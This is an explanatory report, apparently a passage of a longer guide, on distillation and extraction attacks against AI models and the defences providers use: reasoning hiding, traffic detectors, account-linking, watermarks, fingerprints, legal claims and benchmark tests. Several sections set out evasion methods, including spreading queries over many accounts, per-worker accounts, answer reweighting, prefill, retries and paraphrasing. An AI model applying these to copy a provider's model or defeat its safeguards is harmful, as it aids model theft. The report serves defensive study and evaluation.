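Anthropic discourages repeated attempts by tightening the usage limits of accounts that make them. Since 24 September it has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards whose false-positive rate is below 0.1%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

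### What the 90 to 99% estimate measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests these methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the more precise claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

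The estimate covers only reasoning. Distillers can still train on code, tool calls and summaries, so the estimate does not mean that they collect 90% fewer ordinary answers or that their models are 90% worse. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If some attackers switched to a method it had not noticed, the measured total would fall even though the real total had not.

A lab that once collected 500 billion reasoning tokens would now get between 5 and 50 billion. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has 20 billion. With 5 billion tokens, the lab might have to choose a few skills to copy, but with 50 billion it would still have plenty of material.

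OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a similar mixture of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI's API also ties reasoning to the messages before it, and drops the reasoning if someone edits those messages. A classifier checks the text that the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, extraction attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

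The 0.2% success rate is an average over several tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per trace instead of two. But the same average could also mean that one technique in 500 always works and the rest always fail. An attacker who found that technique would use it for every trace, so the most successful remaining attack against OpenAI's models matters more than the average.

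### Costs to legitimate developers

In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would not degrade the experience of legitimate customers. The company acknowledges that the October system does have some drawbacks for them. Many legitimate applications edit earlier parts of a conversation, for example by summarising old messages to save space or putting current stock levels into the system prompt before each request. The table, based on Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation, shows what now happens when they do this on the affected models.

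| What the application does | What happens | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the system prompt, tools or an earlier message | An error, or a dropped block if the developer has chosen that | Add new information at the end; use Anthropic's own features for summaries and tool changes |
| Switches to a model that can't read the reasoning | The API drops the block for that request, without an error or a charge for it | Keep sending the full history, so that the first model can use the block again later |
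| Moves to an unlinked account | The same, on models that tie reasoning to an account | Keep related accounts in one organisation |
| Deletes private data from the history | Later blocks no longer match, and may still contain the data | Delete every thinking block after the data first appeared |

Dropping blocks keeps an application running but can make it more expensive, because Claude may have to work things out again. Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. Customers of Claude's own apps don't have to change anything.

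The garden centre would pay very little for wrongly blocked requests. If it sent 100,000 requests a month, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block 100 of them. At 3,000 input tokens each and $1 per million tokens, they would cost 30 cents. The interruption matters more for an agent that makes many requests to finish one job. At the same rate, a job of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. The centre's software should therefore save its progress so that it can continue after a refusal.

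These defences also cost the provider revenue, because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of their requests. This gives other companies a reason to do less. Anthropic warns that distillers will move to whichever strong model is least protected, so it wants other developers and hosting companies to adopt similar measures.

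O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. A summary may leave out the sentence in which an agent decides to ignore an instruction. This is a serious objection for anyone who runs agents unattended, although O'Shei accepts that written reasoning is not always reliable. Developers can still see the exact contents of every tool call, so the garden centre can record these calls and stop a mistaken refund or email before it goes out, whatever reasoning led to it.

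## Detecting extraction and proving that a model was copied

Limiting what a model's answers contain won't stop all copying, so providers also look for signs of it in their API traffic. If a suspicious model later appears on the market, they can test whether someone trained it on their model's answers. Both kinds of evidence are statistical and can implicate innocent people.

### What traffic detectors measure

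A single extraction query rarely looks strange. The garden centre can't tell whether one photograph of a tulip comes from a gardener or from a rival copying its flower app. Suppose 10% of ordinary photographs show roses, but only 1% of a rival's do, because the rival wants to cover every species equally. If photographs are independent, an honest customer who sends 20 has a 12% chance of including no roses, so a lack of roses is weak evidence of copying. Among 200 photographs, the rival would send about two of roses, while an honest customer would send two or fewer only about once in five million times.

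Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, measured the distances between one customer's images. Their detector works as follows:

1. For each new image, find the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard extreme values.
3. Calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve.
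4. Raise an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

The distances between honest images form something close to a bell curve. Early extraction attacks altered images by fixed steps, so the same few distances kept recurring. With a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught one such attack after 120 queries, soon after it switched from natural images to altered ones. Another attack went undetected for 5,560 queries because it began with 5,000 random images. PRADA raised no false alarms in either case. With a traffic-sign classifier, it needed a higher threshold to catch an attack that used larger steps. That threshold caused many false alarms when a car photographed the same sign repeatedly while approaching it.

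Zhao and colleagues describe SEAT, a 2021 detector that uses a network trained to recognise similar images. It flags accounts that send too many similar pairs. In its designers' tests, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts, and attackers who knew about it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) retested both earlier methods on text queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, and neither did better than guessing. Their own detector turns each query into an embedding and measures a distance D between a batch of new queries and past honest traffic. Gao and colleagues' test for changed models uses the same kind of distance, but calculates it from matching tokens instead of the similarity of embeddings. D is close to zero if the two sets of queries cover the same subjects in the same proportions. To choose the alarm threshold,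 Liu and colleagues measured D between many pairs of honest batches and took the value that only 5% of the pairs exceeded.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch made up entirely of extraction queries. It caught 93.7% of batches in which an attacker sent a tenth of the queries, and 59.0% of those in which an attacker sent a twentieth. In a test on five of the datasets, with a tenth of the queries from an attacker, it caught 93.6% of 1,500-query batches but only 4.8% of 100-query batches.

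The method also needs a clean record of honest traffic. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of that record with attack queries, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches. A provider that keeps updating the record from recent traffic may add undetected attack queries to it.

### Honest customers who look like attackers

Reprogramming a classifier can set off a detector that remembers past queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* describes one that stores a customer's images and raises an alarm when a new image is too close, on average, to the 50 nearest stored images. Reprogramming produces many such images because it sends the same picture repeatedly with slightly different borders.

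The researchers cleared the detector's memory after each alarm to simulate the provider closing the account and the customer opening another. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it. The detector raised 83% to 97% of the alarms possible with these resets. One eye-disease task took 110,400 queries and set off 1,810 alarms. Preparing the border on a local model first reduced this to 14,400 queries and 208 alarms, with slightly better accuracy. The study did not test anyone deliberately avoiding the detector.

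The paper treats reprogramming as theft of computing power, but a paying customer may do it for a legitimate purpose. If the garden centre made 520,000 calls to reprogram a classifier for leaf diseases, the detector could raise its first alarm after 51 queries. The garden centre should therefore describe the project to the provider and get written permission before starting. The same detector would probably miss AReS, which sends each photograph only once, even though AReS trains a local model on the provider's answers.

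Testing a model can also look like copying it. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) inserted simulated campaigns into real chatbot traffic. Honest groups that ran a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

Usage patterns, as distinct from the content of the questions, only partly help to identify extraction. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) models a distillation account and a heavy honest user with similar numbers of sessions and requests. The distiller sends 95% of its requests through the API and pauses about three seconds between them, while the honest user sends 25% through the API and pauses about twelve seconds. These figures are simulation settings, and an honest developer's software may also send nearly all its requests through the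 API at regular intervals.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, and 1,000 of them belong to an extraction campaign. Its detector catches 90% of the extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the upper limit Anthropic gives for its own classifier. The detector produces

1,000 × 0.9 = 900 correct alarms

9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

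Only about 8% of flagged requests are extraction requests, so a provider that blocked them all would refuse about eleven legitimate requests for each extraction request it stopped.

Grouping requests by account makes extraction much easier to detect if the campaign uses few accounts. Suppose 100,000 accounts send 100 requests each, and ten of them send only extraction requests. Each of these ten will set off about 90 alarms, while an honest account will average 0.1. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least five alarms, it will find all ten. The chance that an honest account reaches five is about 7 in 100 million, provided its false alarms are independent.

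The attackers can respond by using 1,000 accounts and hiding one extraction request among 99 ordinary ones in each. The table shows how many accounts the provider would then flag.

| How the campaign spreads its requests | Alarms needed to flag an account | Campaign accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in each of 10 accounts | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in each of 1,000 accounts | 5 | 0 | 0 |
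| 1 in each of 1,000 accounts | 2 | 85 | 460 |
| 1 in each of 1,000 accounts | 1 | 909 | 9,400 |

When the requests are spread this thinly, grouping them by account barely helps. False alarms are also unlikely to be independent, because a customer with unusual work will set off the detector repeatedly. If all 10,000 false alarms came from 100 such customers, even the five-alarm rule would flag 100 honest accounts along with the ten campaign accounts.

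Real campaigns spread their requests across many accounts. The Moonshot relay that Anthropic described used 5,380 accounts, each passing on about six requests per day. At that rate, an account would take 18 days to send the 100 queries PRADA requires.

### Linking accounts to one campaign

Providers can look for accounts that share payment details, internet addresses or devices. If the attacker has disguised these, similar questions may still link the accounts. Khilar built a monitor that looks for accounts whose questions shift towards the same subjects, after discounting each account's preference for particular topics. In every week of its main test on new data, it caught campaigns that used a mathematics dataset, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When attackers mixed in an equal number of ordinary prompts, it still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the setup.

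Those results come from small groups in which 14% to 50% of accounts belonged to campaigns. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. A relay may be impossible to recognise from its questions, because real users write them. *FDINet* (2023) reports over 91% accuracy at identifying cooperating accounts that were copying image classifiers, but that figure alone is not enough to estimate how many innocent accounts a large provider would flag.

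Timing can link accounts even when their questions have nothing in common. Suppose a program has eight workers sharing 40 accounts. When a worker gets an answer through one account, it sends its next request through another, so the total number of requests in progress stays close to eight. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures this with

R = (variance of the total number of requests in progress) / (sum of the variances for the separate accounts)

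R is about 1 for unrelated users and 0 if the total never changes. Other statistics detect different ways of dividing the work among accounts. When a fifth of a campaign's accounts were already known, timing data was enough to identify most of the others within 20 minutes. For several kinds of software that divides the work, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen account from outside the campaign 92% to 100% of the time.

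An attacker can avoid this by giving each worker its own account. In one test, doing so cut the campaign's throughput to 55–61% of its earlier level under tight usage limits, but didn't reduce it under loose ones. A provider also can't tell from timing why accounts are connected, because a company that spreads its work across several API keys produces the same pattern as a campaign.

The provider can check a suspected link by slowing a group of accounts at random times and seeing whether their work moves elsewhere. However, in Khilar's simulations, honest teams with backup accounts failed this test 82% to 98% of the time. A person should therefore review the evidence and let the customer explain before the provider closes an account.

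### The US advisory's recommendations

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave US AI companies three recommendations:

1. Detect abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Signs to monitor include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage out of proportion to a subscription, and individual accounts with enterprise-scale traffic.
2. Subtly change the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from training on them.
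3. Share information among model providers, cloud platforms and companies that resell API access, so that they can recognise a campaign divided among them.

The second recommendation, altering answers, is risky when most alarms are false. A blocked customer sees an error, but one who receives subtly worse answers may rely on them. If only 8% of alarms are correct, as calculated above, about eleven in twelve altered answers would go to honest customers.

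Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, tested a milder version that keeps the answers correct. When a session looks suspicious, the service adds a reference to an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. An extraction program that bases each question on the previous answer may then waste queries on that topic. With GPT-4.1 as the target, the defence reduced the copies' agreement with it by an average of only 6.2%. An attacker can also delay the defence by splitting the questions among separate sessions.

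Sharing information addresses a problem no provider can solve alone. According to the advisory, campaigns switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. But sharing also means that a customer could lose access to several services because of one company's false alarm.

### Planting answers that a copy may repeat

To find out whether someone trained a model on its answers, the provider usually has to question the suspect model.

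A provider can use a secret code to select a small share of queries, say one in 1,000, give each an unusual answer and record the pair. The same query always gets the same answer, so repeating it does not expose the planted answer. A model trained on the provider's answers may learn some of the planted ones, so the provider can later test a suspected copy with the recorded queries.

Planting wrong answers harms honest customers. If the garden centre's app deliberately misnamed one flower in 1,000, customers would get 50 wrong names for every 50,000 photographs they sent. A rival who sent 100,000 photographs would collect only about 100 planted answers.

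A text service can avoid deliberate errors by choosing among equally good answers. When someone asks what to plant in a shady corner, for example, the secret code could select which of ten suitable plants to mention first. Suppose the provider has planted 100 choices of this kind, and a suspect model repeats 35 of them. A model that had never learned from those answers would match about ten. The chance of at least 35 matches is

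p = Σₖ₌₃₅¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹

or about one in 70 billion.

This calculation assumes that an innocent model has a 10% chance of matching each answer. That is true if the code chose the plants at random, but may not be if the provider recorded what its model normally says. Both models may have learned from the same gardening website, which always recommends hostas first. If shared training data raised an innocent model's chance of matching each answer to 30%, it would have a 16% chance of matching 35 or more.

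The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 100 questions were 20 questions each asked in five nearly identical ways, the result would amount to seven matches out of 20. The probability would then be about 0.002, which is still suspicious but far less extreme.

The provider should check the 10% figure by asking unrelated models the same questions, including models released before it planted the answers. If that figure is right, each model should give about ten of the planted answers. Testing twenty such models can expose a badly wrong assumption, but it can't confirm a probability as small as one in 70 billion. The provider should also give the list of questions to an independent party before testing the suspect model, to show that it didn't pick the favourable ones afterwards.

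Even a sound result does not prove that the suspect's developer queried the API. The developer may have bought the answers from a reseller or collected them from web pages where customers had posted them. Planting different answers for different accounts can help trace the source. If the suspect matches nearly all 100 answers, the provider should check whether the suspect is forwarding questions to the original model.

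### Watermarks that pass into a copy

A provider can also put a provenance signal into all its text, which is a statistical mark that a model trained on the text may inherit. For each position in a reply, a secret key puts half of the possible tokens on a favoured list. The model chooses these tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a copy may learn part of that preference. If a suspect writes n tokens and G of them are on the list, the test statistic is

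z = (G − 0.5n) / √(0.25n)

An unmarked model should have a z-score close to zero. If 5,300 of 10,000 tokens are favoured, z is 6, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tests if the tokens were independent. If the copy chose favoured tokens only 51% of the time, the provider would need 90,000 tokens to get the same score. A copier can weaken the mark by mixing in other training data or having another model reword the answers.

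A service that sells embeddings returns no text that could be watermarked. In *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic proposes training the embedding model to perform secret extra tasks. If a suspect model does much better at those tasks than independently trained models do, it may have been copied from the original. Copying an embedding model can take as few as one query for every 40 examples used to train the original, so the owner may have few opportunities to notice the copying while it happens.

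### Dataset inference and fingerprints

An owner who planted no markers can still test a suspected copy for traces of the original training data, using a method called dataset inference. Like membership inference, it relies on the fact that models are more confident about examples they were trained on. A copy can inherit some of that extra confidence even if it wasn't trained on those examples itself. The owner compares the suspected copy's confidence on the original training data with its confidence on similar data that wasn't used for training.

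The difference for one example is usually too small to notice, so the owner has to average over many. Suppose the suspect's confidence, measured as distance from the boundary between classes, is on average 0.05 higher for the training examples than for other examples, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The difference is only 0.7 standard errors with 100 examples in each group, but 5 standard errors with 5,000.

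Dataset inference works best with private data. If the garden centre trained its app on photographs taken by its own staff, there would be no innocent reason for a rival's app to be more confident about those photographs than about unused ones. If it used a public collection, the rival may have trained on the same pictures. The training photographs and the unused ones must also be comparable. If the training photographs were sharper, almost any model would be more confident about them.

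Fingerprint probes are inputs that bring out a model's existing peculiarities. They might be photographs close to a classifier's boundary between two species, or nonsense questions that different models answer differently. The owner can prepare them after the model has been copied, and they do not change the answers that honest customers receive.

A fingerprint is useful only if unrelated models give different answers. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment with nonsense questions, the copy agreed with its target only about six points more than independently trained models agreed with each other. An owner who never tested independent models would have taken the match as stronger evidence of copying than it was. A chatbot giving another company's name as its own is also weak evidence, because it could have learned the name from the text of many chatbots that now circulates on the web.

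### What an owner can do with proof

The provider can close the accounts involved without going to court, and good evidence reduces the risk of punishing the wrong customer. But if the copier has already released the copied model's weights, neither closing accounts nor winning a lawsuit will remove every copy.

Breach of contract is the provider's most direct claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and the joint advisory says the Chinese companies violated US providers' terms of use. The provider has to show who accepted the terms, which account records can help establish, and what that party did with the outputs, which planted answers or watermarks can help establish. Someone who bought a dataset from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms, and a judgment may be hard to enforce in another country.

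The same terms matter to honest developers. Before training a local model with AReS, the garden centre should check whether the terms restrict any model trained on the outputs or only competing products, and whether they exempt private classifiers.

A trade-secret claim has to identify something the owner took reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering by itself as improper, so a claim based on ordinary answers sold to thousands of customers would be difficult to win. A claim based on hidden reasoning would be stronger, especially if the copier used false accounts and techniques designed to get around the provider's protections.

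Copyright is less promising because US law requires a human author, which excludes text that a model generated on its own, and because a copy trained on a model's answers may not reproduce the original's code or weights. The garden centre would have a clearer claim if a rival copied its staff's photographs or plant descriptions.

The US government could also restrict the companies' access to American technology by adding them to the Entity List, which requires exporters to obtain licences. By mid-October, it had not listed any Chinese open-weight model company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation either.

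Congress has several proposals on distillation and model theft. On 22 October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a bill that would direct the standards agency NIST to help companies counter foreign distillation campaigns. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, to pass H.R. 8283, a House bill against the theft of American AI models, and calling for Entity List sanctions. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

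## Testing whether a defence against copying works

Designers have mostly tested their defences with their own choice of models, questions and attacker, so a provider can't compare the defences' success rates. To find out whether a defence protects a particular model, someone has to train copies of that model with and without the defence.

### A test an operator can run

Suppose the garden centre now hosts its own tuned open-weight model as a paid plant-care service. It wants to know whether rewriting the answers would stop a rival from copying the model. It can test this as follows:

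1. Fix the target, the copy's starting model, the questions, the number of queries and the training settings. The starting model should be one that a rival would plausibly choose.
2. Score the target and the untrained starting model on separate test questions.
3. Train some copies on ordinary answers and others on defended ones. Train each kind at least three times with different random seeds, because results vary from run to run.
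4. Measure each copy's accuracy, and its fidelity to the undefended target.
5. Measure what honest customers lose in accuracy, readability, speed and price.
6. Repeat the test with an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and can clean, select or rewrite the answers before training.
7. Repeat it with more queries, and again whenever the API changes.

If A₀ is the starting model's accuracy, A₁ the ordinary copy's and A₂ the defended copy's, the defence blocks this share of what the rival would have gained:

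(A₁ − A₂) / (A₁ − A₀)

Suppose a rival's starting model scores 50%, a copy trained on undefended answers scores 70%, and a copy trained on defended answers scores 60%. The defence blocks half the gain. If the starting model instead scores 68% and the two copies score the same as before, the rival can discard the defended answers and keep the starting model, so the defence lowers the rival's best score by only two points.

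Hidden marks and traffic detectors are meant to identify copying rather than weaken the copy, so they need a different measure. The centre should count their correct detections and false alarms, using unmarked copies, unrelated models and honest traffic for comparison.

### Six ways of copying a text model

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks and ten defences on services that return only text. The attack comparison used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model. Most queries came from a pool of 100,000, of which 80% were real users' chatbot prompts and the rest came from public question sets.

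The table gives the results with 1,000 queries. Accuracy is averaged over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Fidelity measures how similar the copy's replies are to the target's on 3,000 other prompts, where 1 means identical and 0 means about as alike as unrelated sentences. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones in the same reply.

| Attack | How it trains the copy | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
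|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On the target's answers as they are | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | On short answers picked out of the target's replies | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | To prefer the target's answers to the copy's own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | On answers to questions that build on earlier answers | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | By repeatedly comparing the copy's attempts with the target's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
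| GAD | To fool a second network that tries to tell copy from target | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Plain training on the answers did about as well as any other method. SODA's lead of 0.02 points is too small to be meaningful, since the standard error of each average is about half a point. The averages also hide large differences between subjects. GAD had the best mathematics score, 86.05%, but scored only 35.10% on a broad test of knowledge, where plain training scored 58.64%.

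### The missing starting score

Liu and colleagues do not report, even in their appendices, what the starting models or the targets scored on the six accuracy tests, so the 61.10% doesn't show how much the copy learned from the target. Their results with other numbers of queries suggest it learned very little. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then fidelity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
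|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% / 0.343 | 61.10% / 0.337 | 60.54% / 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 0.337 | 61.05% / 0.073 | 56.30% / −0.009 |
| SODA | 60.86% / 0.344 | 61.12% / 0.338 | 61.44% / 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% / 0.350 | 59.10% / 0.349 | 57.69% / 0.350 |

With plain training, using a hundred times as many queries barely changed the copy's accuracy but cut its fidelity to the target by more than half. If copying works, fidelity should rise as the copy is trained on more of the target's answers. The most likely explanation for the flat accuracy is that the starting model, which comes from the same company as the target, could already do nearly everything the tests covered.

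Plain training went through the answers once, in groups of 32, so 100 answers allowed only three or four updates to the weights and 1,000 allowed about 31. With 10,000 answers, repetition rose to 0.464. A copy that repeats itself this much has probably been trained badly, so the drop in fidelity doesn't show that extra answers are useless to a competent attacker.

### Defences that change the answers

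To test the defences, Liu and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B, which has no chat training, as the starting model. They tested three of the six attacks, with 1,000 queries each. The table shows the copies' accuracy under three defences that alter the wording of answers to make them less useful as training data.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
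|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had a sizeable effect, lowering accuracy by 3.5 points and fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. Liu and colleagues conclude that such defences work against only some attacks, because each attack uses the answers differently.

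The amount of training may matter just as much. QEDKS made about 125 updates at ten times the learning rate of plain training, so its copy had more resemblance to the original model for a defence to remove. The plain copy's fidelity was −0.019 even without a defence, so it had no resemblance to remove. A fairer comparison would first tune each attack until its copy clearly improved on the starting model.

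Eight of the nine changes in the table are also smaller than an unexplained 2.8-point difference elsewhere in the study. Plain training with 1,000 undefended answers scored 61.10% in the comparison of attacks but 58.29% in the rewriting experiment, although Liu and colleagues describe the same pair of Llama models for both.

### Marks, fingerprints and traffic detectors

Liu and colleagues also tested three hidden marks that a copy should inherit. One, ADFP, left no signal in the copies made by plain training or SODA, and almost none in the QEDKS copy. The scores for another, GINSEW, were all around 10⁻²⁰ or less, effectively zero, so an owner can learn nothing from the differences between them.

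The third mark, Radioactivity, had a more serious problem because its detector gave nearly the same result whether or not the QEDKS copy was trained on marked answers. The p-value was 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ with marked answers and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 38 million, with unmarked ones, so something other than the mark caused the result. An owner who tested only the suspect model would have mistaken its p-value for overwhelming evidence of the mark.

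DuFFin, a fingerprint test, measures how often a suspect model chooses the same answers as the target on 508 multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an unrelated model, agreed with the target on 36.0%, a higher rate than two of the three copies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also classed as unrelated, agreed on 70.5%, but it is a poor control because it comes from the same developer as the target.

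This test does include the starting model, which agreed with the target 27.8% of the time. The plain copy agreed 25.2% of the time, the SODA copy 25.4% and the QEDKS copy 46.7%. Only QEDKS clearly brought the copy closer to the target, another sign that plain training had transferred little.

The traffic detectors checked queries in batches of 50. MMD compares new queries with past honest traffic, and SEAT looks for similar queries. Both flagged every batch from QEDKS because its templates and follow-up questions looked unusual. When the queries came from the ordinary pool, MMD flagged none of the 20 batches, and SEAT and PRADA flagged one each.

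Liu and colleagues measured false alarms on only four honest batches, so PRADA's false-alarm rate of 25% means it wrongly flagged one batch. MMD and SEAT flagged none, but with so few batches the true rate for either could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). The study therefore can't show whether MMD or SEAT would be safe to use on paying customers.

### What honest customers lose

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measures how much defences reduce the target's own usefulness, which the benchmark does not. It used Qwen3-14B as the target, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model and 10,000 prompts. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems for five of the ten settings.

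| What the service did to its answers | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| Paraphrased them as freely as possible | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| Replaced 30% with wrong answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| Cut them off at 512 tokens | 68.2% | 64.4% |
| Removed the reasoning | 12.6% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing and wrong answers harmed customers more than they weakened the copy. Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made the copy much worse at mathematics, but it did not make the copy worse at programming. Jiang concludes that none of the defences gave strong protection with little harm to customers.

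The target's accuracy fell by 66 points when its reasoning was removed, although deleting the reasoning after a model has reached its answer should not make the answer wrong. The software that removed the reasoning probably deleted or damaged many of the answers too. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to commercial services that hide the reasoning and leave the answer intact.

Jiang also notes that the copy trained without reasoning did much worse than the starting model. A rival would notice this and use the starting model instead, so the fall from 67.8% to 31.4% overstates the protection. Jiang does not give the starting model's score, so the rival's real loss is unknown.

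A defence can also harm customers even when the target's accuracy rises. The trace-rewriting method reportedly raised the target's accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6% and cut the copy's from 57.7% to 8.6%. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examined published training data from the method and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. The method had protected the reasoning mostly by deleting it, which doesn't help customers who want to check the working.

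An AI judge can score readability on a larger scale if people check a sample of its scores. In *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), such a judge rated the naturalness of reasoning 27% to 47% lower under antidistillation sampling. The paper's own method lowered the rating by no more than 6.2%, but the comparison is not neutral because the paper proposes one of the two defences.

### An attacker who chooses what to learn from

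Allouah and colleagues treat copying as a game. The provider changes its answers to make them less useful for training, but can't change them too much without losing customers. The attacker then decides how much weight to give each answer. The attacker's best response is to give answer i the weight

wᵢ = exp(η vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η vⱼ)

Here vᵢ estimates how much a small training step on that answer would improve the copy's performance on a separate set of problems. η controls how selective the attacker is. With η = 0, every answer counts equally. A trace full of repeated nonsense gets a low v and has little influence.

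A provider can use the same reasoning to defend its model, by making answers with a high v less likely. Antidistillation sampling roughly does this. Allouah and colleagues also propose Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation and blends the target's word probabilities with those of a small model. The table gives results for both methods on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, equal weights | Copy, chosen weights | Time to write answers |
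|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

The attacker recovered most of the lost accuracy without sending another query. Measured from the untrained starting model's score of 0.76%, antidistillation sampling blocked about 41% of the gain from equal weighting but only 9% of the gain from chosen weights. Simple filters for repeated words and foreign scripts recovered far less of the lost accuracy.

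That very low starting score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. In tests by Libon and colleagues that also started from Llama-3.2-3B, some defended copies did worse than the starting model, which must therefore have scored much higher there. A tester should give the starting model the same formatting help as the copies, or the share blocked will be misleading.

A defence may also need retuning for each setup. When Allouah and colleagues swapped the small model used in antidistillation sampling for an even smaller one without changing the defence's strength, the target's own accuracy fell to 21%. Testers should therefore compare defences at settings that leave the target about equally useful.

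### Retries and other ways round a defence

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can send, how many different questions they have, and what the API lets them do. They tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 mathematics problems, at strengths that kept the target model at least 70% accurate.

Deleting repeated text before training raised the copy's accuracy well above the published result, which assumed the attacker did not clean the data. With twice as many queries, used partly to retry questions the target had got wrong, the copy's accuracy almost fully recovered at the defence's three weakest settings.

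Some APIs let customers write the start of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. Starting each reply with the word "First" added about five more points. This fixed opening made the target assign higher probability to its likeliest next words, so the defence changed fewer of them. Combined with more queries, prefill brought the copy close to full recovery at every strength tested. Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offered it when Libon and colleagues wrote.

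One suggested way to choose a fair number of queries to allow an attacker is to multiply the number of questions by the average number of tries an honest customer would need to get a right answer. If a defence makes the garden centre's model wrong half the time, a customer needs two tries on average, so the tester should allow 2,000 queries for 1,000 questions. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a right answer, which is easy in mathematics but much harder when the question is why a fern is turning brown.

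Liu and colleagues also tried to remove hidden marks by rewording the answers, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into French and back. For the Radioactivity mark, this weakened the evidence of copying, as the p-value rose from 0.31 to 0.53 after paraphrasing and 0.80 after translation. But the copy's fidelity also fell, from 0.377 to 0.173 after paraphrasing and 0.088 after translation, and translation reduced its accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%.

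Rewriting therefore has a real disadvantage for the attacker. But the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting can hide a working mark, because the p-value before rewriting was already 0.31, which is not evidence of copying. To test this, the experiment would need a mark that the detector reliably finds before rewriting.

Some newer work still omits these tests. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, from October 2026, tests its defence on two additional copies and one filter, but leaves out paraphrasing, selecting correct traces and larger training budgets.

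### From a thousand queries to millions

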